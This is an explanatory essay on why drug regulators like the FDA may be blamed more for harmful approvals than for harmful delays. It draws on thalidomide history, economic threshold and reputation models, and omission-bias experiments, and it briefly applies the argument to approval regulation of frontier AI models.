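# Unequal blame for harmful action and harmful delay, from drug approval to frontier AI

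## The two errors and the claim about blame

A regulator that decides whether a product may be sold can do harm by approving one that hurts people or by holding back one that would have helped them. Since the late 1960s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, have argued that its officials are blamed for harmful approvals but seldom for harmful delays. They say that officials who know this delay too much. Most of the argument has concerned drugs, but it applies to any gatekeeper who expects uneven blame, including the companies and governments that decide whether to release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

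According to a column in The New American, the FDA took more than three years in the early 1990s to approve interleukin-2, a treatment for advanced kidney cancer, and by then patients in nine European countries could already get it. The agency worried about toxicity, because the drug had killed 5 percent of the patients who took it in trials. Doctors could trace those deaths to the drug, but nothing connected the FDA to the deaths of Americans who died of kidney cancer during the review. Sam Kazman, a critic of the agency, supposed that the drug would have helped one patient in ten. Even if he was exactly right, nobody could have identified those patients from their death certificates. Kazman made the general point in *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, by asking how many people died yesterday waiting for a newly approved drug that will start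 saving lives tomorrow.

### Terms

Harmful release means approving, or failing to stop, a product whose harms turn out to exceed its benefits. Harmful delay means withholding or postponing a product whose benefits would have exceeded its harms. By Kazman's figure, interleukin-2 killed some of the people who took it, but its benefits exceeded its harms, so approving it was not an error.

The statistical names for the two errors are confusing because writers use them in opposite ways. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) calls the approval of an unsafe drug a Type II error. Most critics of the FDA call it Type I, as does the essay *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, but *FDA Policies Kill* (Williams, 2018), which is just as hostile to the agency, calls it Type II. The labels differ because a Type I error is the rejection of a true hypothesis, and writers start from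 different hypotheses. If the hypothesis is that a drug does not work, the Type I error is approving a useless drug, but if it is that the drug is safe, the Type I error is rejecting a safe one.

The FDA runs a system of approval regulation, in which a maker may not sell a product until it has tested the product and a regulator has accepted the results. Any such system has a default, which is what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. A sanction is any penalty a decision-maker suffers for an error, such as a hostile hearing, dismissal, a lawsuit or lost reputation.

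### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that contained a chemical relative of antifreeze, and 107 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA did not act on an application within a set time, the drug was approved automatically, according to the agency history *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006). Henninger's *Drug Lag* gives the limit as sixty days.

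Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a scholarly history, and advertised it as completely safe until the ban in November 1961. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, found gaps in the evidence and kept asking for more, and the company withdrew its application once the danger became known. Even so, about 20,000 Americans took the drug in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes as an unregulated clinical trial. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, count 12 American victims; *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation that draws on this history, gives 17. President Kennedy gave Kelsey the highest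 award open to a federal civil servant, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*.

Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices and on the poor evidence behind many medicines, but he did not win enough support for a bill until after thalidomide. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 required companies to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also required the FDA to approve each drug explicitly before it could be sold. Previously, a drug could be sold if the agency did not respond.

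Hooper and Henderson, both critics of the FDA, object that thalidomide did what its makers said it would. They argue that it failed on safety, which the agency could already police, so Congress used a safety disaster to pass a rule about efficacy. This objection is fair to make about the efficacy rule, but less fair to the amendments as a whole. According to *Orphans in the Market*, before 1962 companies could freely give experimental drugs to qualified investigators as long as they labelled them as experimental. The amendments called for rules on this research, including a requirement for participants' informed consent. They also required explicit approval for new drugs, so a missed review deadline could no longer allow a dangerous drug to reach pharmacies.

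Within about a decade of the 1962 amendments, critics were complaining about drug lag, the extra time patients wait for useful medicines that could have reached them earlier. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, where more drugs were on sale and most had arrived sooner. The economist Sam Peltzman compared the years before and after the amendments and concluded that they had done more harm than good. The size of the lag, both then and now, is still disputed.

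Complaints about delay continue. Cover (2026), in *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients*, accuses the agency of stalling treatments for rare diseases by going back on its promises. Journalists also make the opposite charge, as in ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market*. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many of the studies companies owe the FDA after an early approval are late.

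### The claim in four parts

Milton and Rose Friedman gave the argument about blame its best-known form in *Free to Choose* (1980), in a passage that American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA* reprints. They ask the reader to imagine being an official who must judge a new drug. If the official approves another thalidomide, every newspaper prints the official's name on its front page. If the official refuses a drug that would have saved many lives, hardly anyone finds out. The manufacturer protests, but the public takes it for greed, and the families of the dead have no way of knowing what happened. The Friedmans conclude that anyone in that post would reject or delay many good drugs, even with the best intentions. Economists have largely agreed. *Quotations*, a compilation of their published judgments, lists 35 who favour easier approval and only three exceptions, though the compilers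 are critics of the FDA.

The argument contains four propositions, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. People judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions.
2. Nobody can identify the victims of delay.
3. Sanctions therefore fall on harmful release and seldom on harmful delay.
4. Officials respond by delaying more than they should.

Omission bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting. Some, including the replication study *Omission bias*, instead use the term for a preference for inaction in one's own choices. A meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there was some indication of publication bias. The difference was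 larger for morality and blame than for decisions, which fits the critics' argument about how the public treats officials.

Whether omission bias favours delay depends on the default. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if officials did nothing, but since 1962 it has needed their approval. If omission bias were the only cause of unequal blame, a reviewer who let the deadline pass on a dangerous drug before 1962 should have been blamed little. Nothing in the Friedmans' account suggests this, since the victims' photographs would have been on the front pages whether the reviewer had approved the drug or failed to block it.

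That makes the visibility of victims the more important premise. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* illustrates it with an imaginary boy in Michigan. If a new drug makes him gravely ill, television crews film him in hospital and later interview his grieving parents. If he instead dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never hear of the drug. Peltzman writes of "counterfactual deaths" in a passage included in *Quotations*, and The Daily Signal writes of an "invisible graveyard". As early as 1985, an article for the Cato Institute called the casualties of drug lag "largely anonymous".

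These victims are hard to identify because families may not know that a drug exists, and those who do know cannot tell whether it would have worked. Families are much more likely to know about a drug when patients are well organised or when a rare disease has one prominent candidate treatment. A federal court case bears the name of Abigail Burroughs, a young cancer patient whose family tried and failed to get her an experimental drug. In *FDA Delays Have Consequences My Daughter Can't Survive*, Milburn (2026), the mother of a girl with a rare disease, publicly blames the agency. Even these families cannot be sure that the drug would have worked.

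The victims of release are not always easy to identify either. Thalidomide caused malformations so unusual that doctors could eventually trace them to the drug. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common, so doctors could seldom prove that it had caused a particular one. By contrast, Kathleen Slocum, an arthritis patient who appears in Econlib's *FDA Walls Do Not Encircle*, could say exactly what she lost without Vioxx and similar drugs, and described her life as "misery". The proposition holds best for common diseases, obscure drugs and distinctive side effects.

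Visible victims lead to sanctions only if someone is willing and able to impose them. FDA reviewers are immune from lawsuits over their decisions, so the sanctions critics have in mind are congressional hearings, press exposés and damaged careers. Alexander Schmidt, a commissioner in the 1970s, complained of this kind of pressure from Congress. Officials can also be rewarded for withholding approval, as Kelsey was with her medal. But the agency has also been pressed to move faster. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at FDA headquarters against its slowness, and two weeks later, Viscusi and Zeckhauser note, the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* acknowledges this case but argues that the pressure was never extreme, because officials could always say they were doing their job.

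The last proposition says that officials delay more than they should, which requires some standard of how much delay is right. Viscusi and Zeckhauser offer a simple one. Let *s* be a patient's chance of survival without the drug, *i* the amount by which the drug raises it, and *r* the amount by which side effects lower it. Let *w* be the weight on being killed by the drug relative to being saved by it. The value of taking the drug is then

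*s* + *i* − *wr*,

and the patient gains whenever *i* is greater than *wr*. Viscusi and Zeckhauser themselves set *w* at 1, so that a death counts the same whatever caused it. For interleukin-2, if Kazman's 10 percent were lives saved and the 5 percent who died in trials measured the risk, the break-even weight would be 2. An official would have to count one death from the drug as worse than two deaths from the disease to refuse it. A higher weight raises the release threshold, which is how probable it must be that a product is good before the decision-maker lets it out.

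An official might use a weight above 1 in the formula out of fear of a hearing, or out of a belief that killing is worse than failing to save. The critics' charge of excess fits the fearful official better than the principled one. Both would make the same decisions, but former insiders sometimes report fear directly. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing synthetic human insulin in the early 1980s, was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. By his account, his supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". This is a single account from a man who became a prominent critic of the agency.

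Delay also has causes other than blame. The 1962 law requires trials that take years. Staff shortages also slowed reviews, and review times roughly halved in the decade after Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Even Peltzman grants that some of the delay from efficacy tests is useful, because the tests screen out useless drugs and catch some dangerous ones. Thalidomide's danger came to light abroad while Kelsey was waiting for more data.

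No single kind of evidence can settle all four propositions. Formal models can predict what an official would do under given sanctions, but the sanctions themselves are assumed. Experiments can hold the harm equal and vary only whether someone acted, which is impossible in real cases, but their subjects are rarely regulators with careers to protect. The FDA's history shows whom Congress and the press blamed, but it is much poorer evidence of what officials would have decided if they had not feared blame. Statistical methods can estimate how many lives were lost to delay and to bad drugs, but not why the delay occurred. Self-driving cars allow a rarer comparison, since deaths from releasing them and deaths from holding them back both happen on the road, although they are regulated differently from drugs.

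### The same claim applied to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several papers have proposed approval regulation for it. *Certified Safe* models its scheme mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, with the FDA as a second precedent, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as another. If the critics of the FDA are right, an agency of this kind would have the same bias towards delay.

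The default is different for AI, though. When *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, American developers could train and release a model without anyone's permission, so a model could reach the public unless someone acted to stop it. Omission bias would therefore count against a pause, because pausing is the action. It is also unclear whether anyone could identify the people harmed by a pause, such as patients who missed a treatment that a model would have helped to find, or trace a particular injury to a model that millions of people use. Sanctions might come from customers, investors or courts as well as from Congress. A company that decides whether to deploy its own model also gives up revenue for every month it waits, whereas an FDA reviewer earns nothing when a drug sells.

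## Models of an official who expects blame

Even if officials expect more blame for releasing a harmful product than for delaying a good one, their caution may not be excessive, because some bad products do far more harm than a good one does good. A short calculation shows when the blame for each error is proportional to its stakes.

### The release threshold

Suppose a regulator believes that a product is good with probability *q*. Releasing a good product brings society a benefit *B*, releasing a bad one does harm *H*, and withholding the product does neither. The expected value of release is then

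*qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*,

and society gains from release whenever

*q* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is society's release threshold. If *H* and *B* are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the regulator should release anything more likely to be good than bad. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9. As *The threshold model revisited* explains, Pauker and Kassirer worked out the same rule for medicine. It gives how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, based on the treatment's benefit to people who have the disease and its harm to people who don't.

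Now take an official who cares only about sanctions. After a harmful release the official expects a sanction of size S_A with probability p_A, and after a harmful delay a sanction of size S_D with probability p_D. Release carries an expected sanction of (1 − *q*)·p_A·S_A, because the product may be bad. Withholding carries one of *q*·p_D·S_D, because it may be good. The official releases when the second is larger, which means when

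*q* > p_A·S_A/(p_A·S_A + p_D·S_D).

If *H* equals *B*, society's threshold is 0.5. If the two sanctions are equally severe, but 80 percent of harmful releases lead to a sanction and only 10 percent of harmful delays do, the official's threshold is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. With a hundred products that each have a 75 percent chance of being good, releasing them all would give society about 75 benefits and 25 harms of the same size. But the official withholds them all, because releasing them would lead to about 20 sanctions, compared with seven or eight for withholding them.

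Few officials are that selfish. An official who gives harms and benefits to the public the same weight as personal sanctions would have a threshold of 1.8/2.9, or about 0.62, in this example. Caring about the public therefore reduces the gap between the official's threshold and the one that is best for the public, but doesn't eliminate it.

Society's threshold depends only on *H*/*B*, and the selfish official's depends only on the ratio of the two expected sanctions. If these ratios are equal, the selfish official makes the right decision about every product. In the example, the ratio of sanctions is eight to one, which gives the official a threshold of 0.89. That threshold would be correct if the harm were also eight times the benefit. If the harm were twenty times the benefit, society's threshold would be about 0.95, and the same official would release too many products.

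Unequal blame is therefore a distortion only when it is more or less lopsided than the stakes. A critic who shows that officials suffer more for harmful releases also needs an estimate of *H*/*B*, which will differ between a cancer drug and a sleeping pill. Sanctions also have a limit that harms do not, because an official can lose a job only once and a large enough disaster might leave nobody to punish.

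### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

The weight *w* in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's formula, *s* + *i* − *wr*, has the same effect as lopsided sanctions. In their example, a patient with a *w* of 1.5 would only just accept a drug with a 15 percent chance of saving him and a 10 percent chance of killing him, because 0.15 equals 1.5 times 0.10. In the threshold formula, *w* multiplies *H*, so with equal stakes a weight of 1.5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The selfish official with a threshold of 0.89 acts as if one death from the drug were worse than eight deaths from the disease.

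Zeckhauser faced this trade-off when his wife Sally had stage 3 breast cancer. One possible treatment was a bone marrow transplant, but her doctors said the procedure killed 4 percent of patients and they did not like to perform it. When the couple pressed them for the gain in survival, they reluctantly guessed 10 percent. She had the transplant and recovered. On those figures, only someone with a *w* above 2.5 would have refused.

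Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspect that the FDA uses a cruder rule than a high *w*. In their simplified picture of the agency, a drug's risk *r* must fall below one cutoff and its benefit *i* must exceed another. If the cutoffs are a 5 percent risk of death and a 10-point gain in survival, a drug that saves 11 percent of patients and kills 4 percent passes. A drug that saves 30 percent and kills 6 percent fails the safety test, although it would leave far more patients alive. No single value of *w* can produce both decisions, since approving the first drug implies a weight below 3 and refusing the second implies a weight of at least 5. An official who applies separate cutoffs will therefore reject some drugs that reduce risk on balance, even if he or she doesn't fear blame.

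Caution about uncertain numbers makes this worse. An agency may replace its best estimates of both risk and benefit with pessimistic ones. Suppose a drug has an estimated benefit of 12 points and an estimated risk of 4. If the agency instead uses a benefit of 6 and a risk of 8, an expected gain of 8 points becomes an apparent loss of 2. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite research showing that the Environmental Protection Agency sometimes multiplied several worst-case assumptions together and arrived at risks beyond the 99th percentile of the true distribution. They have no comparable evidence for the FDA, and they concede that the law tells the FDA to balance risks against benefits and that outsiders cannot easily see how it does so. The two-cutoff picture is therefore a plausible guess about the FDA's practice.

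### Learning before and after release

So far the official has had two options, but a real regulator can also ask for more data. Doctors have a similar choice. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) calculated two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between. Asking for another trial appeals to an official who fears blame because it postpones the risk of a visible mistake and looks like diligence.

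Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that releasing a drug, like running trials, produces information about it. They show the value of this information with a patient who needs treatment in two successive periods. Each healthy period is worth 1 and each sick period 0. The familiar treatment works half the time, so using it in both periods has an expected total value of 1. The new treatment's success rate is unknown, and every rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely, so the best guess is that it also has a one-half chance of working in the first period.

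The patient should nevertheless start with the new treatment. If it works, the estimate of its success rate rises to two thirds, and the patient stays with it. If it fails, the estimate falls to one third, and the patient switches to the familiar treatment. The expected value is

0.5 × (1 + 0.67) + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.08,

about 8 percent more than the familiar treatment offers. The gain comes entirely from uncertainty. If doctors had already seen the new treatment succeed in 100 of 200 cases, one more success would move the estimate only to 0.502, and there would be almost nothing to learn. When a regulator decides for all future patients, the value of the information multiplies with their number. Viscusi and Zeckhauser conclude that the FDA should prefer uncertain risks to well-known risks of the same expected size, and they believe it does the opposite. They add that the first patients must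 themselves expect to gain, so the argument does not license using them for the benefit of others.

The example works because the patient can switch and can see whether the treatment has failed. Regulators sometimes learn and change course too. According to a count that Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite, of 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later received the agency's most serious printed warning and 16 were withdrawn from the market. But a harm that resembles a common illness may go unnoticed for years, and withdrawing a drug can't reverse the deaths it has already caused.

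*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) makes the opposite assumption about reversal. In its model, the regulator wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. A recall may reverse the approval medically, but it cannot restore that reputation, because observers take the recall as proof that the approval was a mistake.

Together, the two assumptions widen the gap between the official's threshold and society's. Suppose the regulator can withdraw a bad product after it has done a quarter of its potential harm. With *H* and *B* otherwise equal, society's threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The selfish official's threshold stays at 0.89 if the sanction for a harmful release is just as likely and severe after a prompt withdrawal. Releasing a product early and recalling it quickly could therefore end the official's career even if it was good policy.

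In Carpenter's model, the regulator watches harm accumulate in trials and revises its estimate of the product's danger as results come in. It approves the product when the estimate falls below a limit. Early results are noisy, so a low estimate may be luck, and waiting for more data is valuable. The limit therefore starts strict and relaxes as uncertainty shrinks. The regulator almost never approves a product immediately, even one that looks safe enough on the data so far. It never formally refuses a product, but some dangerous products are never approved.

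This leads Carpenter's regulator to delay even though it doesn't dislike uncertainty in itself. Whether the delay is excessive depends on whether the agency's reputation suffers in proportion to the harm and whether its reward for approval matches the benefit to patients. The model also shows how a regulator can have an innocent reason to favour large companies. A regulator that has seen many of a company's products is less uncertain about the next one, so it approves it sooner, sometimes even if the company's safety record is slightly worse than average.

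Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a company that has private information about whether its product is strong or weak. The company can run up to two public trials, and at each stage it may submit the product, test again or give up. The regulator would accept a strong product after one successful trial but wants two successes from a weak one, and it cannot tell them apart. If it approved every product with one success, companies with weak products would submit early too. Where weak products are common enough, the regulator therefore refuses some early applications at random to discourage them, and it wrongly rejects some products and wrongly approves others. It would make neither error if it had the company's information.

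Harmful delay arises in this model when the regulator starts out pessimistic. A company with a strong product and one successful trial expects a refusal, so it runs a second trial that the regulator would not have needed if it had known how strong the product was. Nobody in the model punishes the regulator, whose payoff depends only on the quality of what it approves. Carpenter and Ting allow that the regulator's strict standard may reflect a legislature's fear of disaster, so blame could have an indirect role, but strategic behaviour by companies can cause delay without it.

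### Officials who answer to whoever complains

The threshold model takes p_A and p_D as given. Several economists and political scientists have argued that such probabilities depend on somebody noticing an error and complaining about it.

Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, considers officials who grant or refuse a benefit, such as a visa or a medical procedure. Applicants complain when they are wrongly refused, but not when they wrongly receive the benefit. Superiors are more likely to investigate a decision if someone complains about it, so officials are tempted to approve applicants they should refuse.

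Suppose an official's judgment is right 80 percent of the time and favors refusing a benefit. If superiors investigate every complaint, an honest refusal carries a 20 percent chance of a penalty. If they check only one in ten of the benefits granted, granting this one carries an 8 percent chance, because it has an 80 percent chance of being a mistake and a 10 percent chance of being checked. An official who wants to avoid a penalty therefore grants it. For honest refusal to be the safer choice, the agency would have to check more than a quarter of all grants or ignore more than 60 percent of the complaints.

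The individual official in this model errs towards release, the opposite of what the FDA's critics describe. Prendergast shows that, to counter this, a well-run agency will ignore some legitimate complaints, check too many approvals, and make officials take longer than the information alone would justify. The extra time helps because an official who is surer of a refusal has less to fear from a complaint. Long waits may therefore correct for officials who would otherwise be too generous.

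Prendergast's evidence comes from the Los Angeles police, where the "benefit" to a suspect is not being arrested. In 1998 the department began investigating all complaints against officers seriously. Complaints rose sharply, the department suspended or dismissed more than a tenth of its officers over the following years, and by 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by about half. The timing fits the model, but evidence from one department cannot rule out other causes.

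Prendergast admits that only one side can complain in the model, and says it fits best where the people who lose from an error do not know of it or are poorly organised. Drug approval partly fits this description. A company will protest a wrongful refusal, and patients who take a useless but harmless drug may never learn that it did nothing. But when a drug visibly injures people, their families can complain loudly, and the silent losers are then the patients who never received a good drug. A company's protest is also an unreliable sign of error, since the company wants approval whether or not its drug works. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002) found that complaints improve decisions when clients want what the agency's superiors want, and can worsen them when clients want something else.

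Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, shows how much the direction of the bias depends on which errors come to light. She models a state commission that regulates an electricity company. The commissioner can be tough, by opening a review to cut the company's prices, or generous, by doing nothing. Being tough is right if the company's costs have fallen, but only the company knows for certain whether they have. Commissioners want to decide well and want their peers and future employers to think they are capable.

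The company threatens to "squawk", or publicise the error, if a commissioner is wrongly tough, but stays silent if the commissioner is wrongly generous. Suppose able commissioners judge correctly 90 percent of the time and weaker ones 60 percent, and outsiders cannot tell which kind they face. The outsiders expect tough decisions to prove right about 75 percent of the time. Being judged against that expectation helps able commissioners and hurts weak ones. If reputation matters enough to them, weak commissioners will sometimes be generous when their own information calls for toughness. They cannot always be generous, because outsiders would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, and weak commissioners would want to make one.

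By the same reasoning, weak commissioners would be too tough if interest groups exposed only wrongful generosity. There would be no bias if every error came to light, or if none did. In Leaver's model, selective exposure causes the distortion, so even a commissioner who cares intensely about criticism decides well if critics can see both kinds of mistake. For drugs, "generous" means approving and "tough" means withholding. The model predicts the excessive delay that critics of drug regulators describe if only harmful approvals come to light, and hasty approval if companies and organised patients can expose harmful delays while the harms of approval stay hidden.

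Leaver tested the model on American utility commissions. A commissioner with a long term has less reason to worry about the next job, so longer terms should mean more price reviews when costs are falling. They did, and each extra year of term went with savings of roughly $20 a year for an average household. A rival theory, that companies find it easier to bribe or befriend long-serving commissioners, predicts fewer reviews. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* offers another possible explanation, that commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job. Leaver tried to allow for this in the estimates.

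Carpenter also models pressure from patients, as part of what the regulator gains by approving a drug. The gain grows with the number of patients, the number of people who will lobby for each patient, and the share of patients whom the drug would cure and existing drugs have not. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60 percent of them. A second drug that would cure 80 percent can help only 32,000 of the 40,000 who remain, so the agency is under less pressure to approve it, although it is the better drug. The model predicts faster decisions for well-organised patients with no treatment than for other patients.

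Carpenter had already found something similar in a 2002 statistical analysis of FDA review times. Reviews were faster for diseases with richer patient organisations and more media coverage, while changes of party in Congress or the White House made no apparent difference. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), asthma causes more deaths and hospital stays in the United States than arthritis, but the agency reviews drugs faster for arthritis patients, who tend to be older, wealthier and more politically active. An official who responds to this kind of pressure may review drugs too slowly for one disease and too quickly for another in the same year.

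### What the models leave open

Fear of blame can produce too much delay or too little, depending on who can expose which error. The critics' conclusion that officials delay too much follows from the threshold model when p_A·S_A is large enough relative to p_D·S_D, and from Leaver's model when only harmful approvals come to light. By contrast, Prendergast's officials and Leaver's utility commissioners err towards release. Choosing between these predictions requires knowing who complains, who listens and what happens to the official afterwards.

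Decisions alone do not reveal those facts. An official who fears blame can set the same threshold of 0.89 as one who thinks killing is worse than failing to save, or one who correctly judges that bad products would do eight times as much harm as good ones would do good. Carpenter similarly warns against treating quick approvals for large companies as evidence that industry controls the regulator, because an impartial regulator would produce them too. Experiments can separate some of these motives by holding the harm fixed, as Viscusi did in a study of judges.

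The probability of a sanction for harmful delay is especially hard to estimate, because doing so requires a count of harmful delays, and most of them leave no trace. When Carpenter and Ting tested their model on FDA decisions, they could count bad approvals from what happened after the drugs went on sale, but they gave up on counting wrongful refusals. Most drugs that other countries approve eventually win approval in the United States too, which leaves very few refusals to study, and a drug that every country wrongly refused would be almost impossible to identify.

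## Experiments on judging harmful acts and harmful omissions

The critics' first proposition is that people judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions. It is the easiest of the four to test, because an experimenter can write two versions of a story with the same intention and the same harm, where a person acts in only one. One of the earliest studies asked about giving a child a vaccine that could itself kill, a choice much like a drug regulator's.

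### Vaccines, salad dressing and a risky procedure

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some of the children who received it. Subjects gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who only wanted the child to survive should accept any rate below 10 per 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most subjects answered well below 9, and that the reluctant subjects accepted about 5 on average. Some would accept no risk. In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's formula, a limit of 5 corresponds to a weight *w* of 2 on deaths from the product.

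The study's summary in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, as republished in 2000, reports that subjects became more reluctant to vaccinate when told that some children belonged to a "risk group" for dying from the vaccine, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could show which children were in the group. A risk group for dying from the flu made no difference, so only uncertainty about the vaccine's risk affected their willingness to vaccinate. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspect the FDA of a similar aversion to uncertain risks.

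Subjects were much less reluctant to vaccinate when Ritov and Baron told them that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the flu. Drug regulators can rarely say this about a drug, because the patients it kills are often not the ones who would have died without it.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, used stories of everyday wrongdoing. In the best known, John, a club tennis player, is about to face the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Lendl is allergic. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when Lendl orders it himself. A second story is about a witness to a car accident who either lies to the police or stays silent, and the police fine the wrong driver as a result.

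The 57 students read all the endings side by side. In the tennis story, 37 of them rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it worse. In the accident story, 39 rated silence as less immoral and nobody rated it worse. About a third of the students saw no difference. Among the rest, the difference averaged about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

In another experiment, Spranca and colleagues told 48 subjects about an infection with a 20 percent chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would prevent this but had a 15 percent chance of causing brain damage itself. A second version swapped the two probabilities. Subjects rated treating and doing nothing on a scale from −100 to 100, from the position of a doctor, a patient, and a public health official deciding for many people.

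The official scored an average of −68 for treating when treatment was riskier, and −38 for doing nothing when that was riskier. The official also got less credit for correctly treating (46) than for correctly doing nothing (62). Overall, inaction scored higher than action by 23 points for the official, 14 for the patient and 11 for the doctor, although the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance.

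Most subjects nevertheless favoured the safer option. They preferred to do nothing in only 19 of 144 comparisons when the treatment was safer, and preferred the treatment in three when doing nothing was safer. One subject who chose the riskier inaction explained that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". Critics attribute the same motive to FDA officials, but here it changed few decisions, even though the two risks were fairly close.

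### How large the difference is

Seeing both endings side by side may encourage people to distinguish between them, whereas a newspaper reader usually hears about one official who made one mistake. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the tennis and accident stories with 313 Americans recruited online, each of whom read only one ending of each story.

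People who read about an act still rated the behavior as more immoral than people who read about silence did, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story. They also awarded the victim more compensation, by 0.53 and 0.40 standard deviations. Everyone read the tennis story first, so it could have influenced the accident results, but the two sets of figures are similar.

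The meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, found the same average effect size of 0.45, based on 49 effects from 13 articles. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who read about an act will judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person who read about an omission 62 percent of the time or so, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The confidence interval for the effect converts to a range of about 54 to 71 percent. The effect remained after most corrections for publication bias.

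The average still calls for some caution because it seems to depend a good deal on how researchers combine the studies. Yeung's earlier analysis in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* gave 0.80 with the same numbers of samples and articles.

Even the larger figure is small compared with the imbalance critics describe, in which officials suffer for harmful release and almost never for harmful delay. A small difference in average blame could lead to a larger difference in public pressure if only the angriest people write to Congress or call for a resignation, because a modest shift in the average can greatly change the number of people at the extreme. But these experiments measured only opinions, which subjects could express without effort or risk.

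### Paying to punish

*Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which punishing others cost money. The 580 participants played a game for real money in small groups that stayed together for many rounds. In each round, some players could press a red button, which gave them 40 units of game currency and cost a victim 120. Other players could then press a green button, which restored the victim's money but cost them 40. If the victim was left with the loss, a bystander could propose fines for those who had pressed red and those who had failed to press green. The victim had to approve the fines, and the two of them shared the cost, which was one unit for every three units of fines.

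The main experiment, with 210 players, varied the number of people responsible. One version had one red player and two green players, either of whom could undo the harm. The other had two red players, who both had to press for the harm to occur, and one green player who could undo it. A group that wanted to prevent the harm as cheaply as possible should have fined the green player in the second version, because there was only one. Yet 32 of 37 groups proposed larger fines for the red players. Cost influenced the fines about half as much as the difference between acting and not acting did.

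Many players still thought that a failure to help deserved a penalty. Of the 179 people who had a chance to propose fines for both acts and omissions, 110 proposed a fine, and 86 of those fined someone at least once for not pressing green. In a follow-up experiment with 138 players and equal numbers on each side, the average proposed fine was 4.2 units for pressing red and 1.2 for not pressing green, a larger gap than the opinion studies would suggest.

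The game is a poor model of drug approval in two ways. Players who pressed red took money from someone for their own gain, but an official who approves a bad drug gains nothing from its victims. Green players only declined to pay for damage that others had done, while an official who delays a good drug is directly keeping patients from the treatment. Both differences should make the official's two errors look more alike than the players' two choices did.

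### Causation, intention and norms

Psychologists have offered three main explanations for why people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. People may think that an act causes the harm and an omission merely lets it happen. They may think that someone who acts is more likely to have intended the harm than someone who fails to act. Or they may be applying social norms, which mostly forbid harmful acts and rarely require people to help.

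Spranca and colleagues found good evidence that people judge harmful omissions less harshly because they see them as playing a smaller part in the outcome. In the tennis story, 22 of the 26 subjects who judged silence less harshly and gave a clear answer about causation said that John had played a smaller part in the outcome and that this justified their rating. In a later experiment, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it alone. In another, he is blocking the antenna by standing beside it, and he stays where he is. He does nothing in either case, but 14 of 27 subjects thought the second was worse, where the message would have got through if he had not been there.

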